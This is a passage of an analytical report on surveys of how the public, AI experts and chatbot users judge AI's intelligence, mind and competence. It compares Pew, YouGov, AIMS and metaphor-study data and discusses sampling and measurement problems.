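| Writing a song | 14% | 43% | 16% | 62% |

For every job, experts were more likely than the public to say AI would do better than people. Part of the reason is that fewer experts were unsure. Depending on the job, 4% to 16% of experts said they were not sure, compared with 16% to 29% of the public. But this doesn't explain the gap on driving. Among people who gave an opinion, 54% of experts and 25% of the public thought AI was the better driver. For songwriting, the figures were 17% of experts and 18% of the public.

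The experts' general enthusiasm for AI is another possible explanation. About 47% of them were more excited than concerned about its growing use, compared with 11% of the public. But enthusiasm alone should have raised all their ratings, and experts were harsher than the public about AI's songs, news stories and hiring decisions. Their views also varied more by task, with a balance of opinion ranging from 25 points in AI's favor for driving to 46 points against it for songs. The public put AI behind on all eight tasks, by seven to 40 points.

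AI experts know AI well but are not experts on parole or lending, so their ratings don't measure AI's ability either. They also seem to get more out of chatbots than the public does. Among people who had used chatbots, 61% of the experts and 33% of the public found them extremely or very helpful.

The two groups reversed positions when Pew asked whether AI will "think on its own" in the next 20 years. About 40% of the public thought this extremely or very likely, compared with 25% of experts, and 48% of experts thought it not too likely or not at all likely. Pew did not define the phrase, and experts may have read it more strictly. Still, the answers show that someone can think poorly of AI's work today and expect it to become an independent mind, or the reverse.

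### What people think a chatbot does when it answers

An opinion of how clever a chatbot is depends partly on what a person thinks is happening inside it. The education researcher Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the data from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Nearly all of them knew what a chatbot is for, and 86% chose "write and answer questions with text" over answers such as controlling robots. Far fewer knew how it works. Asked what AI does when it responds to a question, they answered as follows:

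- 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% said it guesses which words should come next, using patterns it has learned.
- 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% said a human in the background writes the answer.

Predicting words is the correct answer, because an LLM builds a reply one piece at a time from what it learned in training. Only 28% of people chose it, little better than the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing it and 44% choosing the database. The question was a little unfair to them, because many chatbots can now also search the web before replying, but a chatbot still composes its reply and is not a database of exact answers.

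People who picture a chatbot as a database have little reason to call it intelligent, however good its answers, because the credit goes to whoever filled the database. They also have reason to expect it to be strong on facts and weak on anything new. YouGov's respondents gave roughly those ratings in July 2026, when AI led by 26 points on factual knowledge and trailed by 12 on creativity, although nobody has checked whether the people who picture a database are the ones who gave these ratings. People who picture a chatbot following a script should be even less impressed, because the programmers would have done all the thinking in advance. In the same survey, a third of people thought that AI learned to write from rules that programmers wrote down.

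Knowing that chatbots work by predicting the next word could raise or lower people's opinion of AI's intelligence. Word prediction can sound like the autocomplete on a phone, and Turing observed that people see less intelligence in behaviour they can explain. But people who know that the chatbot has no stored answer may be more impressed when its predictions add up to a working computer program. Mishra's data cover what people believe about how chatbots work, but not how that belief changes their estimate of AI's intelligence. An experiment that explained word prediction to half its participants would test this better.

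Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot retrieves verified facts are likely to believe it when it is wrong. Only 51% knew that "hallucination" means an AI making things up, and another 21% thought it meant that AI creates images in its mind. People trust calculators without thinking them intelligent, so thinking of chatbots as databases could make people trust them more but admire them less.

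In an earlier British poll by Public First, 31% of adults were confident that they could explain how modern AI models work. Respondents thought the models were best at maths, which the pollsters took to mean that people were unsure of AI's strengths. The public's answer looks more accurate now. In July 2026, the AFP news agency reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

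### Ratings beside measured performance

Driving is the clearest case of people rating AI below its measured level. In spring 2026, 14% of Americans thought AI better than professional drivers and 54% thought it worse. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Few respondents can have judged from experience, because only 5% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they ever ride in a driverless car.

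The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's cars operate in selected cities, and its human benchmark is ordinary drivers, who may be worse than the professionals YouGov asked about. Driving well also involves more than avoiding crashes. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure, a mistake that most human drivers would avoid. A respondent thinking of such failures could call AI the worse driver without being wrong about the crash record.

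People also appear to underrate AI at medical diagnosis. In spring 2026, 22% thought it better than professionals at diagnosing illness and 38% thought it worse. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a test in which the company's system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The test left out parts of a doctor's work such as examining and reassuring patients, but it did measure diagnosis, which is what the survey asked about.

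People may hold AI to a higher standard than doctors. Respondents to the 2023 poll by Dupont and colleagues generally wanted a diagnostic AI to be at least 90% accurate before doctors' offices used it, but only 32% thought human doctors were that accurate. Microsoft's system would fall short of 90%, although it beat the physicians by a wide margin. IT-Online reported that in an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, more people expected AI diagnosis and treatment advice to improve patients' health than to worsen it (38% to 33%), but six in ten would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on it.

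Thinking of AI as a database leads people to overrate its reliability when it lacks an answer. A database with no matching entry returns nothing, but a chatbot may invent an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In the firm's October tests, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A single rating of "AI" for accuracy therefore combines products that behave very differently.

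Part of the mismatch may come from human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. For example, people might doubt that AI can diagnose a rare disease because a person needs years of training to do it.

No benchmark can check whether AI thinks better than the average person. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers, and nobody has agreed on which problems make up thinking. A test of olympiad mathematics and rare diseases would put AI far ahead of the average person, who can do neither, while a test of jokes and ethical dilemmas would have no answer key. YouGov's three kinds of question gave three different results, so an overall score would depend on how much each kind counted.

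The average person is just as hard to define. Researchers can calculate an average score on one test, but someone who is average at arithmetic may be an excellent judge of character, and the survey question doesn't specify which ability matters. Two respondents could agree completely about what AI can do and still give opposite answers, because one was thinking of exam questions and the other of common sense.

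## Surveys of AI's mind, human-likeness and competence

People can rate AI highly at translation without believing it thinks. Some researchers have therefore asked people how far AI can think or feel, while others have inferred people's views from how they describe AI. Two American projects have measured these views repeatedly since ChatGPT's release, with seemingly conflicting results. In one, people credited AI with more analytical ability in 2023 than in 2021. In the other, between 2023 and 2024, people came to describe AI as warmer and more like a person, but slightly less competent.

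### Ratings of AI's mental abilities since 2021

The Sentience Institute, which studies how people treat digital minds, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. The 0-to-100 ratings of AI's mental abilities that Anthis and colleagues collected in late 2021 and spring 2023 come from this survey.

Americans credited AI with far more intellect than feeling both before and after ChatGPT. The average rating for "thinking analytically" rose from 62.7 to 67.1, and for "being rational" from 51.4 to 53.8. Average ratings for emotions and feelings rose from about 34 to about 37. The 2021 ratings were already higher than the researchers had predicted, which agrees with the early forecasts of machine intelligence that Zhang and Dafoe collected in 2018.

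*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compares 93 answers and combined scores across the two surveys. Even if no opinion had changed, four or five of those comparisons would have passed the usual 5% test of significance by chance. After a correction for this, only nine changes remained significant. They included changes in the overall mind rating, particularly its analytical thinking item, in the feeling that AI is a threat, and in the estimated likelihood of sentient AI within 100 years. Most opinions hardly moved during the months in which ChatGPT became famous.

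After ChatGPT's release, Americans thought somewhat better of AI's reasoning, but the share who believed that some existing AI is sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, did not change significantly. It was 18.8% in 2023. Scores on a separate scale of anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities to things that are not human) did not change significantly either.

The rise did not last. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a third wave of 1,099 adults, surveyed in November and December 2024. The average across the four abilities was 45.6, compared with 45.5 in 2021 and 48.6 in 2023. Judging by the spread of answers in 2024, both the rise and the fall are too large to be sampling error alone. The team had not yet weighted the 2024 average to match the census, but the sample already matched it closely, so weighting should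 make little difference.

The published average does not show which of the four ratings fell. Respondents in 2024 may have rated AI's reasoning lower, or they may have rated its reasoning the same and become surer that it has no feelings. In the same wave, 17% believed that sentient AI already exists, 45% did not and 38% were unsure. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute surveyed people again in 2025 but gives no results.

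### Ratings of chatbots

A respondent rating "robots/AIs" might be thinking of ChatGPT, a factory arm or a film character. The team therefore asked another 1,099 adults about LLMs alone between May and July 2023, naming ChatGPT as the example. LLMs scored 57.7 for analytical thinking, nine points below robots and AIs in general. That gap is twice as large as the rise in the general score between 2021 and 2023.

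LLMs rated below AI in general, which seems odd because they were the most impressive AI most people had ever used. The definitions may explain some of this gap. The main survey called robots and AIs "intelligent entities" and gave virtual copies of human brains as an example. The LLM survey, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), defined LLMs as algorithms that recognise, summarise and generate text after training on massive datasets. An algorithm sounds less clever than an intelligent entity. The LLM survey also dealt mainly with AI's dangers, while the main survey dealt mainly with its moral treatment. Separating the effect of the wording from people's opinion of chatbots would have required giving each definition to a randomly chosen half of one sample.

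The LLM survey covered 14 capacities, ten more than the main survey. The researchers looked for groups of capacities that the same people tended to rate high or low, a technique called factor analysis, and found three:

- Thinking and getting on with people: thinking analytically, being rational, understanding human values, being friendly with humans.
- Self-direction: seeking power, having its own motivations, deciding its own goals.
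- Feeling: having feelings and experiencing emotions.

How friendly people found ChatGPT was related to how rational they thought it was, but had almost no connection with how much they thought it could feel. A person can evidently find ChatGPT clever and friendly while denying that it feels anything.

People who saw more mind in LLMs also trusted AI more, felt less threatened by it and were less cautious about its development. Yet between 2021 and 2023, the public's mind ratings and sense of threat both rose. Something that affected nearly everyone, such as the period's heavy news coverage, could have raised both without changing which people were most worried.

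### Sorting nearly 12,000 metaphors

Cheng and colleagues recruited about 1,000 Americans a month for their study of metaphors through the paid survey website Prolific. They lost July 2023 and May to July 2024 to technical problems, leaving twelve months of answers from a sixteen-month period. They told participants that they wanted to know how people were thinking about AI and that the metaphor did not have to be accurate.

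To group the 11,790 usable answers, the researchers first deleted words such as "AI" that appeared in nearly all of them. They then converted each answer into an embedding and used a program to find clusters of nearby embeddings, which represent similar answers. The program found 50 clusters containing about 80% of the answers and left out the rest because they were not close enough to any cluster.

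The team then read the clusters and merged similar ones until 20 groups remained. For example, they combined answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef mixing ingredients, and called the result "synthesizer". Finally, they added each leftover answer to the nearest group if its meaning was close enough to the group's average. About 90% of answers ended up in one of the 20 groups. The table lists twelve of the groups.

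| AI is like a... | Share of answers | Trend, May 2023 to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Mirror | 4% | Fell |
| Child | 4% | Rose |
| Synthesizer | 3% | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |

The merging relied on judgement, and another team might have put "computer" and "tool" together. Such choices affect the trend for any one metaphor but not the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence, because the researchers calculated those for each answer separately.

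### Turning a metaphor into a score

The human-likeness score, AnthroScore, compares how well "he" or "she" would fit in place of "AI" with how well "it" would. The researchers added the language model's probabilities for "he" and "she", divided the sum by the probability for "it", and took the logarithm.

As an invented example, suppose that for "AI is a teacher" the model gives "he" a probability of 0.5, "she" 0.3 and "it" 0.1. The ratio is (0.5 + 0.3) / 0.1 = 8, and its logarithm is about 2.1. For "AI is a calculator", the model might give "he" and "she" 0.01 each and "it" 0.8. The ratio is then 1 to 40, and its logarithm is about −3.7. A score above zero means that the sentence sounds more natural about a person. The researchers counted every answer that scored above zero as human-like and reported the percentage of these answers each month.

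The score measures whether people talk about AI as a person, not whether they think it has a mind. People who compared AI to a human brain were crediting it with human-level reasoning, but the score will usually count their answers as not human-like, because "It is like a human brain" sounds more natural than "He is like a human brain". A tenth of all answers compared AI to a brain, so the score probably misses much of what psychologists mean by mind perception.

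The researchers scored warmth the same way as competence, using a direction that runs from cold words to warm ones. Warmth covers being kind, friendly and trustworthy, and competence covers being capable and intelligent. The words for both came from published lists with 6,180 entries.

One participant compared AI to a wise old friend who knows a lot and gives helpful advice, and that answer scored positive for both warmth and competence, as expected. Other scores are harder to defend. "Shoddy thief" was scored as warm, and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. An answer describing AI as a computer that predicts the next word without understanding was scored as warm but low in competence. Such errors should mostly cancel out in an average over a thousand answers, as long as they are equally common in every month.

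### What changed between 2023 and 2024

Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of human-like metaphors for AI rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. The metaphors "teacher", "friend" and "assistant" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became rarer.

These percentages appear to be relative changes, so the shifts may be smaller than they sound. On a scale from −1 to 1, a rise in the average from 0.05 to 0.07 would be a 40% increase, although few people would notice any difference between the two sets of metaphors. Cheng and colleagues tested each trend by correlating the monthly averages with time. With only twelve months, a correlation must be at least about 0.58 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation for human-likeness was well above this at 0.80, but those for warmth (0.62) and competence (−0.60)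 only just met the threshold. Eleven of the twelve months came before the gap that began in May 2024, so the single month after it, August 2024, may have strongly influenced the results.

The rise in human-likeness is therefore the best supported of the three findings. It is also the least informative about perceived intelligence, because human-like metaphors did not portray AI as more competent than other metaphors did. Across individual answers, human-likeness was associated with slightly lower competence, but the correlation was almost negligible.

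As the average competence score fell, the metaphors people used for AI also changed. "Computer", "synthesizer" and "search engine", three of the four most competent metaphors on the researchers' scale, became rarer. "Friend", which was very warm but only middling in competence, became more common. Someone who called AI a search engine in 2023 and a clever friend in 2024 would probably have lowered the average competence score, but may well have come to think AI more intelligent, because a clever friend can work things out rather than only find what others have written.

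Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in participants' trust in AI, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised that to 21%. Warmth and competence predicted trust about equally well. Older participants trusted AI more than younger ones did, even though they described it as less competent. Men described AI as warmer and more competent, but less human-like, than women and non-binary people did.

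The researchers did not claim to know why the metaphors changed. They surveyed different people each month and suggested that others follow the same people over time to find out whether using AI changes their metaphors.

### Why analytical ability rose and implied competence fell

Both results could be right because they cover different periods. AIMS recorded a rise between late 2021 and spring 2023, and the metaphor study began just as the second AIMS survey was ending. Opinion could have gone up until spring 2023 and down afterwards.

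Two more surveys suggest that public belief in AI's mind and intelligence may have peaked in spring 2023. In the AIMS survey, the average mind rating had returned to its 2021 level by the end of 2024. When YouGov asked whether AI will become more intelligent than people, the share who thought it already had or probably would was highest in April 2023. ChatGPT was new to most people then, and few had used it long enough to find its mistakes. But the evidence for a peak comes from three different measures, each with only a few readings or a small change.

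People had rated LLMs lower in 2023, so the AIMS ratings could also have fallen because more respondents in late 2024 pictured chatbots when they read "robots/AIs".

The measures also differ. AIMS respondents gave a number for AI's ability to think analytically. Cheng and colleagues calculated competence from the words that tend to appear near the ones people used, and that score falls when people start describing AI as a person. The same respondent could have rated AI's analytical thinking higher in 2024 than in 2023 and still have chosen a metaphor with a lower competence score. Neither study can rule this out, because neither gave both measures to the same people. A researcher could test it cheaply by adding the metaphor question to the next AIMS survey.

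The warmth finding is easier to reconcile with AIMS, where the average mind rating, which includes feelings, fell between 2023 and 2024. Respondents to the LLM survey treated friendliness as a kind of social competence and not as a sign of emotion, which may explain how people can call AI a friend without crediting it with feelings.

### How Prolific participants differ from the public

The two projects also recruited differently. AIMS used commercial panels, with participants chosen to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, while the metaphor study used Prolific. In 2024 the AIMS team tested the effect of this difference by giving the same questionnaire to its national sample of 1,099 people and to 1,510 Prolific users recruited through the site's "Representative Sample" option.

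The two groups gave statistically significantly different answers to 82% of the questions. With so many respondents, even fairly small differences count as significant, but some of the gaps were large, as the table shows.

| | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of AI's mental abilities (0 to 100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Believe that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
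| Believe that it does not | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure whether it does | 38% | 25% |
| Believe that sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Have a bachelor's or postgraduate degree | 39% | 51% |

The five-point gap in mind ratings is larger than the three-point rise that AIMS found between 2021 and 2023. If the team had moved to Prolific for its 2023 survey, and the gap had been the same then, it would have reported a fall of about two points. Prolific users were more open to the idea that sentient AI could exist one day, though fewer of them thought it already existed. These differences add to the doubts about Jones and Skiena's comparison, because its second sample came from Prolific.

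Pauketat and colleagues found that age, sex, income, politics, contact with AI and similar characteristics did not explain why Prolific users rated AI's mental abilities five points lower than the national sample did. Based on those characteristics, Prolific users should have given ratings about two points higher, so adjusting for them widens the unexplained gap to about seven points. The gap comes from something the team did not measure, perhaps a habit of thinking carefully about survey questions or an interest in science.

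Cheng and colleagues described their sample as nationally representative after checking its gender, ethnicity, education and age. The AIMS team's finding weakens that claim, because samples can match on such characteristics and still differ in their views of AI. The public as a whole may choose different metaphors, and in different proportions. Prolific users are less likely than the public to believe that AI is sentient, so a national sample might well have described it in more human terms from the start.

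The trends are more reliable than the levels, because the researchers used Prolific throughout and a constant difference between its users and other people would not create a change over time. But the difference may not have been constant. Prolific users had much more experience of talking to AI, so their views may have changed earlier than the public's, or in response to things most people had not yet seen. The findings describe how a well-educated group with unusual experience of AI came to talk about it, and are weaker evidence about the country as a whole.

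### Metaphors that a chatbot may have written

Another problem with asking for written answers about AI is that participants can have AI write them. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants from a popular online research platform said they had used LLMs to help answer open-ended questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of the research, under 10% did so very often, and the most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

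The same research found that text from LLMs is more uniform and more positive than what people write, especially about social groups. If a growing share of Prolific users let a chatbot write their metaphors during 2023 and 2024, the average metaphor could have become warmer without anyone's opinion changing. To guard against this, Cheng and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, compared every answer with ChatGPT's, and removed 276 that were too similar. A participant who retyped a chatbot's suggestion in different words could still have gone undetected.

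Later evidence suggests that the problem is small on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 4,800 answers from 12 survey companies, in which fewer than 1% contained text that a person probably hadn't written. At a thirteenth company, the figure was about 16% of 400 answers. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, so it had an interest in the result. The tool looks for machine-written text, so it may also miss ideas that a person borrowed from AI and rephrased.

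AI-written answers might explain part of the rise in warmth, but they are a poor explanation for the whole pattern. More positive answers should have made AI sound more capable as well as warmer, whereas the metaphors came to imply slightly less competence.

### Whether AI experiences anything

Consciousness and intelligence are different, but people's beliefs about one may affect their judgement of the other. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about subjective experience, defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain.

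Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI with subjective experience would exist by a certain date. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that one already existed, and the median researcher gave 1%. The medians were 30% for the public and 25% for researchers by 2034, and 60% and 70% by 2100. The public was also more doubtful that AI would ever have subjective experience, with a median of 25% for the chance that it never will, compared with 10% among researchers.

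The public's average for the present was 16%, three times the median, because most people gave a low figure and a minority gave a high one. This agrees fairly well with AIMS, in which about one in six Americans believed in 2024 that sentient AI already exists. Both surveys suggest that a substantial minority believe AI has experiences now, while most people doubt it or are unsure.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked which jobs an AI could do as well as a human without subjective experience. A majority of the public thought it would need such experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list for which a majority of the researchers thought so.

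The belief that AI cannot feel may help to explain the public's ratings of AI at work. Therapy and judging court cases were among the tasks at which YouGov's respondents most often called AI worse than professionals. Someone who believes that a therapist must be able to feel, and that AI cannot, has to conclude that AI is a bad therapist, however helpful its advice, so better chatbots would not raise that person's rating much. To show that people reason this way, a survey would have to ask the same people about both AI's feelings and its ability. The belief cannot fully explain the gap between the public and AI experts, because in Pew's survey they were furthest apart on driving, a job that hardly anyone would say requires feelings.

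## Whether people who use chatbots rate AI as more intelligent

In YouGov's July 2026 poll, Americans who said they use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to say that AI answers questions better than humans, whether the questions need factual knowledge, complex reasoning or creativity. YouGov's article doesn't give the size of these gaps. If a third of the 1,110 respondents were heavy users, the margin of error for that group would be about seven points, so the poll could have detected only large gaps.

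Experience should teach people where AI is strong and weak, so heavy users might rate it higher than others do on some kinds of question and lower on others. The AI experts in Pew's survey did this, rating AI far higher than the public did on driving but judging its songs more harshly. Higher ratings on everything look more like general enthusiasm, although the public may underrate AI on all three kinds of question.

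Avid users also trust AI more than users overall do, but they are at least as likely to worry about its accuracy. In another YouGov survey, 82% of avid users trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 69% of all users. Accuracy was a concern for 63% of avid users and 59% of all users.

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, published separate figures for non-users, light users and heavy users. It surveyed about 1,300 American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with most taking part both times. In the past month, heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day, light users between once and a few times, and non-users never. The Center asked about AI's effects over the next ten years, not its intelligence, but some of the benefits it asked about depend on AI being good at something.

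| Expect AI to have a positive effect on... | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| The United States overall | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Employment and jobs | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 6% | 7% |

The gap between heavy users and non-users is widest for medical research, where AI can help only if it is capable. Part of the gap comes from non-users being unsure, but among people who gave an opinion, 76% of heavy users and 40% of non-users expected a positive effect. The two groups were about equally likely to expect harm to jobs (57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users). These results make sense if heavy users think AI is more capable, because a capable AI could both discover drugs and replace workers.

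### What users think of the models they use

In January 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 500 American adults who had used an LLM how the models' intelligence compared with their own. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 49% thought the models they used were smarter than they were, with 26% saying "a lot smarter" and 23% "a little smarter". Another 18% thought the models were about equally smart, about 20% thought them less smart, and 14% did not know.

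These figures can't show whether users are more impressed than non-users, because the question was about "the LLMs you use", which non-users couldn't answer. The closest comparison is between forecasts. Among the Elon users, 53% thought it likely that LLMs would surpass human intelligence in the most important ways within ten years. Two months later, 60% of YouGov's respondents, who included non-users, thought AI already was or would probably become more intelligent than people. YouGov's question was easier to agree with because it set no deadline, and only about half of the Elon sample answered the forecast question. Still, the comparison gives no sign that users expected more of AI than everyone else.

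Many users seem to have meant that the models know more than they do, not that the models think better. Only 39% said the model they used most showed the capacity to think and reason at least some of the time. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's full results, another 31% said it did so only a small amount of the time, and 18% said not at all. At least a tenth of users must therefore have called the models smarter than themselves without seeing much reasoning, even if everyone in the 39% also called them smarter.

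The answers also depend on how smart people think they are. Women were more likely than men to call the models a lot smarter than themselves (30% against 20%), a difference only slightly larger than sampling error could produce. Users with college degrees were more likely than other users to call the models a lot less smart than themselves.

Of the 500 users, 48% used LLMs less often than several times a week, and 27% said they were not at all skilled with them. If using chatbots changes opinions, these people may have used them too little for that to happen, and a survey that only separates users from non-users would understate the effect of regular use.

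### Contact with AI and belief in its mind

The AIMS survey asked people how often they interacted with AI and what mental abilities they thought it had. In exploratory analyses, Anthis and colleagues found significant differences in opinion by frequency of interaction, age and gender. The differences remained significant after a correction for family-wise error, the chance of at least one false positive across a set of tests. They are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't show that interacting with AI caused them.

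Such an analysis also has to separate using AI from hearing about it, which is difficult because the same people tend to do both. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 91% of heavy users had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of non-users. A regression, which estimates the link between two things while holding others constant, can separate the two only if enough people use AI heavily without hearing much about it, or the reverse. Annenberg's sample of 1,320 included only about 40 heavy users who had heard little about AI, so any estimate of the effect of heavy use without media exposure would depend largely on their answers.

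People who have more contact with AI do not always rate it higher. In the AIMS team's 2024 comparison, Prolific users had talked to AI far more than the national sample had, but they rated its mental abilities lower. Adjusting for contact and other characteristics widened the gap. More contact may therefore go with slightly higher ratings among otherwise similar people, but other differences between Prolific users and the national sample matter more.

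People who are familiar with AI also seem readier to believe that chatbots are conscious. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that in a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, most American participants credited LLMs with at least some conscious experience, and those more familiar with AI credited them with more. In a later study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants first rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). They then rated it on 20 mental states, ten related to intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear, hope and guilt. They also reported how often they used digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

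Respondents to the AIMS survey on LLMs judged intelligence and experience largely separately, so a link between familiarity with ChatGPT and belief that it is conscious is weak evidence of whether familiar users think it more intelligent. The belief could also lead to the familiarity, since people who suspect that ChatGPT has an inner life have more reason to talk to it.

In January and February 2023, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular users of Replika, an app in which a chatbot acts as a friend or partner, and 135 British and American adults who did not use it (*Chatbots as Social Companions*, 2023). On a scale from 1 ("very harmful") to 7 ("very helpful"), users rated Replika's effect on their social interactions at 5.16 and on their relationships with family and friends at 4.84. Non-users expected a relationship with such a chatbot to be harmful.

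In both groups, people who thought the chatbot more conscious and more human-like also had better opinions of it. Guingrich and Graziano had considered that a machine with an apparent mind might disturb people instead. The finding fits the AIMS survey, in which people who saw more mind in LLMs also trusted AI more. Neither study can show whether seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people like it or the reverse.

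Guingrich and Graziano's comparison of chatbot users and non-users is poor evidence of how using a chatbot affects people. They recruited the users from a Reddit forum for Replika, where people who had tried the app and disliked it would be rare. The non-users came from Prolific, read a description of Replika with pictures, and had to imagine being users. Also, 70% of the users were men, compared with 42% of the non-users. Guingrich and Graziano scored the chatbot on consciousness, subjective experience, agency and human-likeness, but gave no separate score for intelligence.

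A comparison of companion users with everyone else might come out differently now. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with LLMs such as ChatGPT and Claude. These users probably resemble the general public far more than members of a Replika forum did in early 2023. However, the center's main survey, in May 2026, again covered only companion users, 1,000 of them.

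### People who know less about AI

Regular users in the survey Mishra analysed were no better than other people at saying how a chatbot produces an answer. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions. In four small polls, however, between 64% and 74% of people predicted that those who know more about AI would want to use it more, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

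In one of the studies, 401 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, took the 17-question test. They also reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, including image generators and writing assistants such as ChatGPT, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("on a weekly basis"). Usage scores were about 0.09 lower for each extra correct answer, so a person with 15 correct answers would score about half a point lower on usage than someone with 10. Test scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation in use.

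The researchers' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. If an AI predicts which jokes people will find funny, someone who knows little about AI may conclude that it has a sense of humour and be awestruck, while someone who knows about pattern-matching sees a more ordinary process. To test this, Tully and colleagues asked 1,000 Prolific users how much they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and how capable AI is of seven tasks, including composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane.

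People who knew less about AI found it more magical but thought it less capable. On seven-point scales, answering five more questions correctly was associated with rating AI about 0.65 points less magical and about 0.35 points more capable. People with low scores were also more afraid of AI's effect on humanity. Knowledge seems to reduce awe of AI while increasing confidence that it can do a job. The capability result agrees with Pew's finding that AI experts rated AI higher than the public did on most jobs.

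If people who know little about AI use it more, their low ratings of its capability should lower the average among heavy users. Heavy users surveyed by YouGov nevertheless rated AI higher, so something else must outweigh this effect, such as enthusiasm or good experiences with chatbots.

In the Mechanical Turk study, people who were readier to adopt new technology knew more about AI and used it more. Heavy users therefore probably include both technology enthusiasts who know a lot about AI and people who know little and are amazed by it. A poll that reports one figure for all heavy users averages the two groups together.

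Careless answers may account for some of the link between low knowledge and high use. The average usage score in the Mechanical Turk study was about 1.8, less than "once or twice" in six months. Someone who clicked at random would average 3 on that scale and do badly on the test, so they would appear to know little about AI but use it more than average. Tully and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks, which reduces this problem but probably does not eliminate it.

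They also compared 27 countries and found that those with more AI expertise were less receptive to AI in an Ipsos survey from late 2021. Careless clicking can't explain this result. However, the measure of expertise combined data such as job titles, programming activity and coursework, so it describes a country's AI workforce better than its general public. Countries with large AI industries also tend to be richer. When the researchers adjusted for a single index of life expectancy, schooling and income, the association shrank by about 40% but remained significant.

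*Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary of the research for marketers, warns that companies that advertise AI as magical might lead people to overestimate it. People who know little about AI gave it lower capability ratings, but this doesn't rule out the risk because none of them had just seen an advertisement.

### How a gap can arise without anyone changing their mind

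If people who already think highly of AI are the ones who start using it, this selection effect can make it look as if using AI raised their opinion of it.

Suppose people rate AI's intelligence from 0 to 100 and 20% of the population use chatbots. Users rate AI at 60 on average and non-users at 50, so the national average is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52. A few years later, half the population uses chatbots.

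If using a chatbot raises a person's rating of AI's intelligence from 50 to 60, the national average will reach 55 when half the population uses chatbots, but the gap between users and non-users will still be ten points.

If using a chatbot has no effect and the first users already rated AI higher, the 30% of the population who start later will still rate AI at 50. The users' average then falls to (0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 50) / 0.5 = 54, which cuts the gap to four points and leaves the national average at 52. A gap that shrinks as use spreads, while the national average stays flat, would therefore point to selection.

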